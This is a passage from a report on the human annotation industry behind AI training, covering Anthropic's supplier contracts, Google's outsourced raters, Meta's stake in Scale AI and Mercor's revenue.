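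Any set of instructions leaves gaps. When 30 annotators fill them using their own judgement, their different habits partly cancel out in the data, but a rule from the supplier pushes every annotator in the same direction. Measuring agreement between annotators does not detect this, and the supplier's own test items would probably reward annotators for following the rule.

Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), the contract it offers suppliers, makes the supplier responsible for "staffing, instructing, and managing" the people who do the work. The likely reason is employment law. American courts consider who controls the work when deciding who employs someone, and the agreement makes the supplier pay for any claim that Anthropic is a joint employer. Surge itself faces a lawsuit over whether its annotators are employees. A developer that wrote every rule and spoke to annotators daily,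 as Anthropic did in 2022, would find it harder to argue that they were someone else's staff. Developers therefore have a legal reason to limit their involvement in the instructions, even though they ought to know them well for the sake of the training.

Surge may have negotiated different terms, and an order for a particular job can override the standard ones. Under the standard terms, Anthropic owns any intellectual property that a supplier creates in connection with the agreement. If those terms applied, the leaked spreadsheet may well have belonged to Anthropic before anyone there had seen it. Under those terms, the supplier must also cover claims that its work infringes copyright, unless the claim arises from Anthropic's written instructions. If a publisher sues, who pays could therefore depend on who chose the websites, which gives Anthropic a stake in the answer it gave. Nothing in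 the published reporting contradicts that answer, but Surge has not confirmed it.

### Checking the data instead of the rules

A developer can detect conspicuous rules in a supplier's guidelines without reading them, by checking the data and testing the model trained on it. Anthropic's terms allow it to inspect work before accepting it, and it pays only for what it accepts. A reviewer who pulled out 50 medical questions and found that annotators had chosen a refusal every time would know that something was wrong, and so would anyone who asked the finished model about a headache. Bai and colleagues needed no leaked document to discover that their annotators tended to favor responses with broken links.

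The reply is weaker when a rule affects few comparisons. Suppose a supplier's rule makes annotators choose the wrong response in 1 per cent of comparisons, and a researcher judges a random 300 afresh. The rule will have affected about three of them. At the 63 per cent agreement rate of 2022, the researcher will also disagree with the annotators on roughly 110 for ordinary reasons, so three more will not stand out. Sorting the data by topic would help, but the researcher has to know which topic to examine, and reading the guidelines is the quickest way to find out.

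Omissions are even harder to find by checking individual comparisons, since the absence of Stanford's website doesn't make any single comparison look wrong. The gap appears only when someone counts the sources across the whole dataset, which is easy to do, but people might not think of it.

Suppliers sometimes know more about annotation than their customers. In 2022 Surge relabelled a Google dataset that sorted Reddit posts by emotion and judged 30 per cent of the original labels to be badly wrong. Google had used workers in India, some of whom had labelled sarcasm about cold McDonald's food as love. Surge was advertising its own services, but its examples are convincing, and a company with that experience may well write better guidelines than a researcher with little time.

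Even so, the developer could ask to see the instructions. The standard agreement gives Anthropic the right to examine "deliverables", meaning work that the supplier hands over. This doesn't clearly include instructions that the supplier keeps to itself, but Anthropic could add them to an order. A researcher could read 83 pages in a day, and the legal risk should be smaller too, because reading the instructions involves less control over annotators than writing them. It is hard to see why a developer would check only the data when reading the instructions takes so little work.

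### Pay and working conditions

Anthropic has said more about how suppliers should treat annotators than about what instructions to give them. Its standard agreement requires crowd-work suppliers to meet the minimum expectations in a separate set of wellbeing standards and to "consider" the best practices in them. The agreement links to those standards but does not list them. It leaves pay to the supplier and specifies that the rates Anthropic pays for a service are not wage rates.

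The agreement contains no minimum wage, but Anthropic told the news agency AFP (2025) that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour. It also said that subcontractors must follow rules on wellbeing when annotators deal with sensitive content. The value of the $16 minimum depends on where the annotator lives. AFP interviewed a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 cents a task, and $16 an hour would probably raise her income greatly. In California, $16 was slightly below the legal minimum wage of $16.50 at the time, whereas in 2022 Anthropic had tried to pay its annotators well above the state's minimum. The requirement also makes little difference to anyone earning DataAnnotation's advertised rates, which start at $25.

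To enforce the minimum, Anthropic would need to know what annotators are actually paid. Its agreement requires suppliers to keep accurate records and make reasonable efforts to answer its due diligence questions, but its explicit right of inspection covers the work delivered, not the payroll.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models, also mention annotators briefly. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the section on crowd workers shares a single page with the account of training data. ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards*, a machine-written summary of the wording for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, gives the main point, which is that Anthropic's contracts with data-work platforms require fair and ethical pay and safe working practices wherever the annotator lives. These commitments concern labour, and Anthropic could meet them all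 without having read the instructions that annotators follow.

The card that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a proprietary mix of data that includes "public and private datasets". The private datasets would presumably include purchased preference data, along with much else. The newest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, appeared in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review that concentrates on what is new, covers the card's account of training under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary", which suggests that little had changed.

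### Software engineers at $280 a task

Some of the people who compare answers for Anthropic earn many times its $16 minimum. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes Marlin, a project in which the supplier Snorkel AI had about 1,000 software engineers assess Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The article draws on interviews with annotators and on Snorkel's project guidelines. Two annotators said they received $280 a task.

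For each task, an engineer chose a real software project from a list of thousands and devised a change to it, such as a security fix. The engineer then wrote a prompt describing the change, compared the code from two models and chose the better result. Follow-up prompts tested how well the models kept track of the conversation. The engineers did not know which model versions they were judging.

A task took about an hour, but Snorkel's reviewers sent some submissions back for more work. An engineer who spent three hours on a task would have earned about $93 an hour, less than the top rate of $110 that Scale AI and Mercor offered software engineers. Ten thousand such tasks would cost $2.8 million in annotators' pay, not counting Snorkel's share. That is within the range estimated above for all 1.4 million of Meta's Llama 2 comparisons.

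Part of this work is easier to verify than a preference between two chat answers, because a reviewer can run the code and see whether a security fix blocks an attack. But one annotator said the project also aimed to make Claude Code's output simpler and easier to maintain. Experienced engineers disagree about what that means, so the guidelines matter a good deal there. Those that Business Insider saw came from Snorkel, and its report does not establish whether Anthropic had written, approved or read them. Neither company responded to the publication's questions.

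## Google's outsourced raters at Appen and GlobalLogic

The raters who assess chatbot answers for Google work for suppliers such as Appen, an Australian company, and GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Japan's Hitachi. They earn far less than the engineers who assess Claude Code. Many of them judged search results and advertisements before early 2023, when they began rating answers from Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini. Outsiders know more about this arrangement than about most because the raters organised through a union and talked to reporters, and because Appen, as a listed company, has to announce the loss of a major customer.

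### From the pay rise to the lost contract

The dispute began over pay at RaterLabs, an Appen subsidiary whose only known client was Google. *In Response to Worker Demands*, a statement from the raters' union, CODE-CWA, says some raters earned as little as $10 an hour, although Google had set a $15 minimum for its outside workforce in 2019. The raters started a petition in May 2022 and met RaterLabs' managers that October. From January 2023, Appen paid them $14 or $14.50, depending on seniority. Accounts of a rise "from $10 to $14.50" compare the lowest old rate with the highest new one. Michigan Public's *Google's 'Ghost Workers' are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023) puts earlier pay at roughly $10 to $13 and reports that Appen promised $15 by the end of the year.

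Google said that its suppliers managed all the raters' employment terms, but the union says Appen discussed the pay rise with Google before announcing it. Google's rules also affected what raters received. Its standards on health care and sick leave covered only people who worked on Google assignments for at least 30 hours a week and had access to its offices or internal systems, and Appen capped raters at 29 hours.

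A year later Google dropped Appen. In its *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024), Appen told investors that it had received notice on 20 January, with no prior warning, and that all work would stop by 19 March. Google had provided $82.8 million of Appen's $273 million revenue in 2023, about 30 per cent. The gross margin on that work was 26 per cent, so about $61 million went on paying the crowd and $21.5 million was left for everything else. In its *Update on cost management* (2024), Appen promised to save $13.5 million a year, less than two thirds of the lost $21.5 million, and to eventually close two North American offices. Silva reports that at least 100 direct employees lost their jobs, but the number of raters who lost theirs is unknown.

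The evidence does not establish whether the pay rise led Google to end Appen's contract. The union estimated that the rise was worth about $10 million to raters, equal to 12 per cent of what Google paid Appen in 2023, so Google would have noticed if Appen had passed the cost on. Google attributed the decision to efficiency and said that "new suppliers" would take over the work. Appen's *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025) shows that revenue from other customers grew by 16 per cent, largely from generative AI projects. This growth replaced about $31 million of the lost $82.8 million.

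### Dismissals at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic had been rating Google's AI answers since 2023, and it is unclear whether it took over any of Appen's work. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) follows Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher who became one of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters" in May 2023. By that summer the company was hiring up to 20 people a week and using staffing agencies to find more. Generalist raters started at $16 an hour. Super raters, who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more. Agency workers earned about two thirds as much as their colleagues.

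In January 2025 Levario and other union members sent a survey about pay and conditions to all 1,800 raters through GlobalLogic's social channels. Two weeks later the company banned using those channels during working hours. Levario complained to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on a Monday morning, and by one o'clock Levario had lost his job. The company fired two more people involved in the campaign that spring. It also laid off hundreds of raters in the first months of the year, and by May about 1,400 remained.

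More dismissals followed in August, when more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, according to HR Grapevine's (2025) summary of a Wired investigation. One contractor asked why and heard only that there was a "ramp-down on the project". Workers alleged that the company wanted to silence protests about pay and conditions, and Goreja adds that some feared they had trained the systems that replaced them.

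The evidence of retaliation is much stronger for Levario than for the 200. He was dismissed within hours of a reply to his complaint, whereas GlobalLogic had been shrinking the project for months and may have had less work from Google. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that handles such charges, could not decide cases for much of 2025 because it had too few members. In December its docket still listed the February charge, NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), as open.

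*Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports Google's response that the raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet", Google's parent company. Google added that it audits suppliers against its code of conduct. The NLRB has rejected a similar argument about other workers. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) reports that the NLRB found that Google and Accenture jointly employ a group of writers and analysts and must bargain with their union. Both Google and the union have appealed the decision in court.

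### How the buyer's power reaches the rater

Google can leave a supplier easily because it has many others. Silva links it to 15, and in 2025 Google also cut ties with Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in the company. Suppliers have far fewer customers of Google's size. Silva found single clients that provided 14 to 48 per cent of a supplier's revenue. TELUS, another Google supplier, lists losing major contracts as a business risk and says clients may push for lower prices as they consolidate. A supplier given about eight weeks' notice has little time to find other work for thousands of people.

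At Appen's margin on Google's work, $74 of every $100 went to the crowd and the company kept $26. If a buyer in this position got a 10 per cent discount and pay did not change, the company would keep $16, a fall of 38 per cent. To avoid that, it could cut pay or get raters to complete more tasks per paid hour. The second option is easier when pay is already close to the legal minimum. At $14.50 an hour, a rater costs $1.21 for a five-minute task and about 73 cents for a three-minute one. The contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how often Google asked for a discount, but a supplier that lowers its price to win work faces the same loss of margin.

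Subcontracting adds another round of bidding. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the raters' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, found at least seven staffing firms under GlobalLogic and suggests that GlobalLogic may make them compete on labour costs. The Christian Science Monitor counted some 90 contractors recruiting for this kind of work in 2024, many of them competing for GlobalLogic's business. A worker at the staffing firm Digitive said the man in charge of rating projects for Google told staff at a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", explaining that they had not yet won the project.

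This power has limits. The RaterLabs raters won their pay rise, and Appen dismissed six of them in June 2023 but reinstated them within the month. Suppliers of scarce skills can also charge much more, as Surge AI does. But a degree protects a rater only if the buyer needs the rater's expertise. One worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted biology experts, and that people without doctorates were now doing the same work.

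### Minutes per answer

Raters have complained about deadlines since Google's chatbot work began. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) draws on interviews with six raters and on internal documents, which show deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer. Raters had to judge whether answers were specific, current, coherent and not misleading. Under the guidelines, they were to judge helpfulness using "your current knowledge or quick web search" and did not need "a rigorous fact check". One sample answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines classed as a minor error.

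That approach is sensible for a film date but riskier for the dose of a blood-pressure drug, an example in the same instructions. A rater who has three minutes to check an answer may miss a wrong dose, just as an annotator who skims may miss an invented statute.

The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggests that deadlines remained a problem two years later. Of 160 American data workers, 69 per cent had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. A Digitive worker on Google projects checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task. A TELUS worker who reviewed videos said that anyone who took ten minutes over a five-minute task was paid for only five, which would cut $14 an hour to $7. Under such a rule, careful workers earn less per hour, as they do when paid per task.

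The survey was distributed through social media and workers' own networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. Respondents worked for 28 suppliers on many kinds of task. The report says that 87 per cent "regularly" got tasks they were not adequately trained for, but this seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". A smaller but still large share, about 46 per cent, said it happened at least several times a week.

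### Questions outside a rater's field

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a prompt if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge it, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new instruction, which TechCrunch saw: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required a consent form. One rater objected that skipping had seemed meant to improve accuracy by passing the prompt to someone better qualified.

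Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* describes the change as an internal directive from Google. If that is correct, Google made the change itself, unlike Anthropic, which says it had never seen the list on Surge AI's website. A directive from Google would also be hard to reconcile with the company's 2023 statement that suppliers decide the "tasks assigned" to raters.

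One argument for the new rule is that raters who can skip freely may leave the hardest prompts unrated. Some also skip for reasons unrelated to expertise. In the 2025 survey, more than 60 per cent of respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time. Another argument is that a rater without medical training can still judge whether an answer about drug doses is clear and well organised.

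Whether that judgement does harm depends on how Google uses it. Suppose one answer gives the correct dose and the other is wrong but better written. A rater who cannot check the dose will prefer the second for its style and attach the note. If Google keeps separate scores for style and accuracy and discards accuracy scores that carry such a note, the rating does no harm. If it combines everything into a single preference, the training data favours the wrong dose. Google does not explain in its published replies which it does.

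### Google's reply, and the effect on Gemini

Google told Engadget that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but are, in aggregate, "a helpful data point" for measuring how well its systems work. It also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new benchmark that checks a model's answers for accuracy against the material supplied with a question. The benchmark can catch some errors in the finished model, but it does not measure the quality of the ratings.

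In 2023 Google told Alba that ratings did not directly affect its models' output, but in the same reply it said that it collected them on a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models". In RLHF, ratings affect the chat model only indirectly, through the reward model. Google's search engine uses ratings similarly. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* that about 16,000 contract raters score search results, and that no single score moves a page, but together the scores help to test and train the ranking system. Gemini may work differently, but Google's reply does not rule out that the ratings influence it considerably.

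The deadlines and the wording of the rules are well documented, since reporters saw the instructions themselves. The claim that they made Gemini less accurate is an inference. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, warned Congress in 2023 that the pace could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous", and AWU-CWA and TechEquity wrote that the no-skip rule risked reducing accuracy. Neither had a way to test this. Testing it would require training two versions of the model, one on hurried ratings and one on careful ones, or at least comparing Gemini's answers on specialist questions before and after the change while accounting for Google's other changes. The raters also could not tell which model they were judging. One saw an answer that began by giving a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, a phrase associated with OpenAI's GPT-4, and could not find out why. Google said that it did not train Bard on ChatGPT's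 data.

### Suppliers to five technology companies

Silva's 2026 map of at least 30 suppliers to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia suggests that Google's way of buying is common. Amazon has 18 suppliers, and Google and Microsoft have 15 each, so many suppliers must serve more than one of these companies. Twenty of the suppliers have their headquarters in the United States, although much of the work happens in poorer countries.

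The counts are a rough guide. A supplier appears on the map only if a journalist, a union or one of the companies has mentioned the relationship, so Amazon may lead partly because people have written more about it. The counts also don't measure how much each supplier sells, and "data work" includes labelling images for self-driving cars as well as comparing chatbot answers. The study does not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest buyers of preference data.

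Silva relies on Fairwork for evidence on working conditions. Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, scores companies out of ten using documents, surveys and interviews with workers and managers. It had assessed only four of the 30 suppliers, and all four scored below five. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and one protected workers' freedom to organise. Four companies are too few to generalise to the other 26, but Outsource Accelerator's *Oxford report highlights poor conditions for AI gig workers* covers a wider Fairwork assessment of 15 platforms, including Appen, Scale AI and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. All 15 fell short of basic standards.

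SOMO asked the five technology companies, Appen and Scale AI for comment, and Silva quotes three replies. Amazon referred to its supply chain standards, which require suppliers to provide safe conditions and treat workers with respect. Appen said it had introduced new rates since the assessment, so everyone now earns at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI called Fairwork's method "overly subjective in key areas" and said its safeguards keep earnings at or above local minimums, though it pays by the task. Checking that claim would require records of how long each task takes, including any unpaid time.

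## Meta's stake in Scale AI: when a customer buys the supplier

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Several of Scale's other customers competed directly with Meta, and they had been sending Scale confidential data and unreleased products. Google, which had cited efficiency when it dropped Appen, turned away from Scale, a much larger supplier, because of Meta's stake.

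### Scale AI before the deal

Wang started Scale with Lucy Guo in 2016, when he was a first-year student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its contractors labelled text and images for earlier kinds of AI, and, according to Contrary Research, the company expanded into satellite imagery and online shopping. But by May 2024, spending on generative AI drove 90 per cent of Scale's business, Fortune (2024) reported.

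Scale recruits annotators through its own platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. Over time it added better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), a single annotation could cost up to $100. Scale also sold evaluations of finished models, and software for companies and government agencies that wanted their own AI applications.

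Sources told Reuters that Scale's revenue was $870 million in 2024. Google, the largest customer, paid about $150 million of that, or 17 per cent, and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. OpenAI, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were customers too, and Meta had been one since 2019.

Meta already owned a small stake in Scale. Meta and Amazon were among the new investors when Scale raised $1 billion in May 2024, at a valuation of nearly $14 billion (Scale AI, 2024). Google still planned to increase its orders the following year, so a rival's small stake does not seem to have troubled Google.

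### What Meta paid for

The price valued Scale at about $29 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier and 33 times its 2024 revenue. Weinberg's *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake* reported that the money would go to Scale's existing shareholders. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) puts Scale's revenue over its entire history at $2.5 billion, so Meta paid nearly six times that amount for less than half of the company.

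Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer, took about ten Scale employees with him and kept a seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

The deal also extended Meta's commercial relationship with Scale. But Meta had already bought data from Scale for six years without owning a large stake, so access to annotators can hardly explain the price. Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed that April, and Meta probably made the deal in large part to bring in Wang.

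### What a supplier learns from an order

Suppose a developer orders 20,000 comparisons of answers to Japanese tax questions, to be made by accountants within six weeks. The supplier can guess from the subject and the deadline that the developer wants to sell to Japanese accountants, and roughly when. The prompts probably show where the current model does badly, since a developer has little reason to pay for comparisons on questions the model already answers well. The guidelines show the developer's priorities, including when it wants the model to refuse.

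The supplier can learn even more from the answers, which usually come from the model in training, so annotators may see its work months before the public does. If each pair compares a new version with an old one, the votes also measure the developer's progress. For example, if annotators prefer the new version 70 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a gap of about 0.85 between the two versions' scores, and the supplier can calculate this as soon as the developer can.

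A rival with this information could hire the same accountants first or release a competing product sooner. It could also use the better answers as instruction data for its own model. The votes would help it less, because its model makes different mistakes. Much of the information loses its value quickly because the developer soon replaces the model that produced the answers, but plans for new products and languages stay valuable for longer.

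Every supplier learns these things, including those that serve several rivals at once. After the deal, Scale's competitors advertised their neutrality, meaning that no developer owned a large part of them. An independent supplier that leaks a customer's plans risks its whole business and gains little. Meta would lose money as a shareholder if customers left Scale, but as a developer it might gain far more from knowing what those customers were building.

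Customers had less reason to worry about Meta's share of the profits. If Scale had made a 15 per cent profit on the $200 million Google planned to pay it, Meta's 49 per cent share would have been about $15 million, a trivial sum for either company.

### Who left, and why

Within days of the announcement, five sources told Reuters that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. Google had been spreading its work among more suppliers for over a year, but now it wanted to move all its key contracts. It had talked to several of Scale's competitors that week. Two sources said the structure of such contracts would let Google leave quickly. Microsoft was also pulling back from Scale, and one source said xAI wanted to leave.

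OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence that customers objected to the new owner. Right after the deal, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, indicated that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. Less than a week later, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported a spokesperson's confirmation that OpenAI was winding down the work. The spokesperson said the wind-down had begun before Meta's investment because OpenAI needed more expertise than Scale could provide, and that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data. That explanation would suit a company that did not want to accuse a supplier of anything, but Reuters' sources also said OpenAI had decided to pull back several months earlier. It had increasingly turned to newer suppliers such as Mercor.

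Google's planned spending of $200 million was equal to 23 per cent of Scale's 2024 revenue. In July 2025, a month after the deal, Scale cut about 14 per cent of its workforce, mostly in data labelling. In a memo to staff quoted by The American Bazaar, Droege blamed the cuts on Scale having expanded its generative AI capacity "too quickly" and built up "excessive bureaucracy". But he also wrote of the need to "win back customers that have slowed down work with us".

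### Scale's assurances

Scale answered its customers' worries within a week. Writing for the company, Lennon and Levinson (2025) said in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that Scale remained independent and would not give Meta access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information. They said Meta's contract would carry the same protections and restrictions as every other customer's. Wang would take no part in day-to-day management or customer operations, and would have to keep what he knew confidential and follow conflict-of-interest rules, including recusal. Two weeks later, Droege said in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had no "preferential access".

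These promises mostly concern what Meta can see in future. Wang had run Scale until that month and must have known a good deal about what its customers were ordering. A duty of confidentiality forbids him to share that knowledge, but he still has it when he decides what Meta should work on. Recusal works best when conflicts are rare, and Meta's head of AI has a conflict whenever Scale's board discusses a rival developer. Scale also pointed to its security certificates, but these cover its systems and procedures, not what its directors already know.

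There is no public evidence that Meta has obtained a competitor's secrets through Scale. But a customer would find such a leak very hard to detect, and a developer that can buy similar data elsewhere has little reason to risk using Scale.

Neutrality also matters for Scale's evaluation laboratory, SEAL, which published more than 450 evaluations of over 50 models in 2025. A company that Meta half owns therefore evaluates Meta's competitors, and developers cite some of its benchmarks when they release a model. Bias in these evaluations would be easier to detect than a leak, because anyone can rerun a benchmark whose questions are public.

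### Exposed documents and spam

Later that June, Business Insider reported that Scale kept instructions for Google, Meta and xAI projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were labeled "confidential". Manuals for Google's project described Bard's weaknesses and how annotators should help correct them. Other files listed annotators' private email addresses and named people whom Scale suspected of cheating. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly.

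Surge AI's guidelines became public in the same way a few weeks later. Open links are convenient for a supplier briefing thousands of freelancers, many of them short-term. Google worried that Meta, as a shareholder, might learn its priorities from Scale, but the links were a risk too, since for a time any annotator could have sent those priorities to Meta or anyone else by copying a link.

Inc. obtained internal documents about a different problem, the quality of work on a Google project called Bulba Experts between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises Inc.'s findings. Scale was supposed to staff the project with specialists, but the documents describe "spam" from annotators, including gibberish, false information and explanations copied from ChatGPT. A former manager who reviewed submissions said that nobody checked whether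 people had the degrees clients required, and that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some annotators returned after Scale removed them by hiding their location.

In response, Scale told staff in memos to reject or remove annotators from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would also have excluded honest annotators there. It advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect machine-written text.

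Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The two accounts don't entirely conflict, because the documents show what annotators submitted and Scale was describing what it delivered. Former workers said that reviewers could not catch all the spam, so some probably reached Google, but nobody outside the two companies knows how much.

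Google paid Scale about $150 million in 2024 and planned to pay more in 2025, which suggests that it was satisfied or had not noticed the faults. But it began looking for other suppliers more than a year before the Meta deal, at about the time the period covered by the documents ended, though no one has shown that the spam was the reason.

casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* makes a broader accusation. It cites a year-long investigation by the news organisation Africa Uncensored, which found that Scale had recruited thousands of highly qualified people as "AI tutors" and left them idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay. In the essay's view, the experts were there to impress investors. There is a more innocent explanation for some of the idleness, which is that demand for a given speciality comes in bursts and a supplier needs people ready. That would not explain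 giving experts' work to people without the qualifications, which is also what Inc.'s sources described.

### A merger without merger review?

American law requires companies to notify the competition authorities before large purchases of voting shares. Purchases of non-voting shares are generally exempt, although the authorities can still challenge a deal that harms competition. The newsletter article *Meta Befriends Scale AI* suggested that buying non-voting shares could spare Meta some scrutiny while the Federal Trade Commission was pursuing it over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It compared the deal with earlier ones in which large technology companies hired the leaders of the startups Inflection, Adept and Character.AI without buying the companies outright.

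The argument for treating the deal as a merger is that Meta got Scale's leader, nearly half of any future profits and a longer commercial relationship, while its rivals lost a supplier that most of them had used. A formal review could have attached conditions, such as an outside monitor to check that customers' information stayed away from Meta. Without such a review, customers could rely only on Scale's assurances and their contracts.

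However, Meta gained no voting rights in Scale and hired only about ten of its people, and Meta's rivals had plenty of other suppliers to choose from. Surge AI already had higher revenue than Scale in 2024. The head of Handshake said demand had "tripled overnight" after the news, and the head of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both men were promoting their own companies, so Google's talks with several suppliers in the week of the deal are better evidence that it had alternatives to Scale. OpenAI had moved much of its work away from Scale before Meta invested.

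Annotators can switch suppliers as easily as developers can, so when Google took its projects elsewhere, Scale's former annotators could follow them. Google probably received poorer data for a few weeks, in the new suppliers' early batches. Developers can also hire annotators themselves, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Reuters that many wanted to do so to keep their data secure.

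The deal therefore seems unlikely to have cut Meta's rivals off from human data for long. It may have raised their costs for a while, since several large customers were looking for new suppliers at once, but contract prices are private and nobody has published a comparison. The concern about information is harder to dismiss. Rivals responded by leaving Scale, which protected information about their later orders but did not change what Wang already knew.

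### Scale AI in late 2026

Scale survived the loss of customers better than many expected. It told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, about 15 per cent more than in 2024. Scale AI's *Scale's next era* (2026) says the company's data business saw "strong year-over-year growth", performed best in the second half of the year and "is now profitable", which implies that it wasn't before.

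Revenue from Scale's data business cannot have grown by very much in dollars. The company's total revenue rose by less than $130 million, and it says its applications business more than doubled its revenue in the second half of the year. Scale also reports more than $1 billion in "new business", but this seems to mean signed contracts, some of which customers will pay for later. Scale does not publish how much Meta spends with it. Some of the money that replaced Google's may have come from Meta, which would make the data business more dependent on its largest shareholder.

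Droege's first priority was to shift investment from data labelling to applications, the AI systems that Scale builds for particular organisations. Its application customers include Cisco, BP, the insurer Allianz and the Mayo Clinic. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Scale two contracts worth nearly $200 million in total, and the company also works for the government of Qatar. The data business has expanded into training environments and into robotics, for which it delivered more than 150,000 hours of recordings and other data in 2025.

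In August 2026 Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became Scale's chief executive. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reports that Scale expects applications to overtake data within 18 months, or by about the beginning of 2028. But deSouza expects the need for data labelling to keep growing as companies find more uses for AI.

That growth may not come from the leading developers. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scale dismissed dozens of people in early December 2026 from its frontier data team, which serves those developers. Scale said it was still investing in that business and was restructuring the team to meet customers' changing needs. It had roughly 1,300 full-time employees in mid-2026 and was aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue for the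 year, little more than its 2025 revenue.

It is unclear how many of Meta's rivals have returned to Scale. Faisal names OpenAI and Google among the laboratories that the frontier data team helps, but does not say how much they now buy. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a short report on Scale's next finance chief, lists its customers as the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the Department of Defense. It also describes Wang as Scale's chairman, though in June 2025 Scale had compared his position to that of any outside director. If he is chairman, Meta's head of AI now leads the board of a company that still wants to sell data to Meta's competitors.

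## Mercor's accounts: where the money for expert data goes

Scale AI unintentionally helped turn Mercor into a competitor, one of those that gained most when Scale's customers left. In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor, a young staffing agency that used language models to interview applicants, for 1,200 software engineers. According to The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025), the engineers complained about missing pay, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, decided to sell to developers directly. Most suppliers keep their finances private, but in July 2026 journalists reported on financial documents that show how much Mercor takes in and how much of that goes to annotators.

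### Revenue, customers and a $20 billion valuation

The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, counting everything customers pay before Mercor pays its annotators. That was 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. Model developers provided about 91 per cent of the first-half total, or $559 million. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

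A Chinese summary of the same report, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), adds Mercor's forecasts. The company expects startups and large companies outside the AI industry to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and developers to provide less than a third of revenue by 2030. Its fundraising documents already list the bank Citi and the investment firm Blue Owl as customers. The 2030 forecast is ambitious, because even if sales to developers stopped growing now, other sales would have to grow about twentyfold for the developers' share to fall to a third.

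In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. The investors included Nvidia and Salesforce, and the round let employees sell shares. That valuation was ten times Mercor's annualised revenue of $2 billion in June, but about 30 times what it would keep from that revenue after paying annotators.

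### Where $100 from a developer goes

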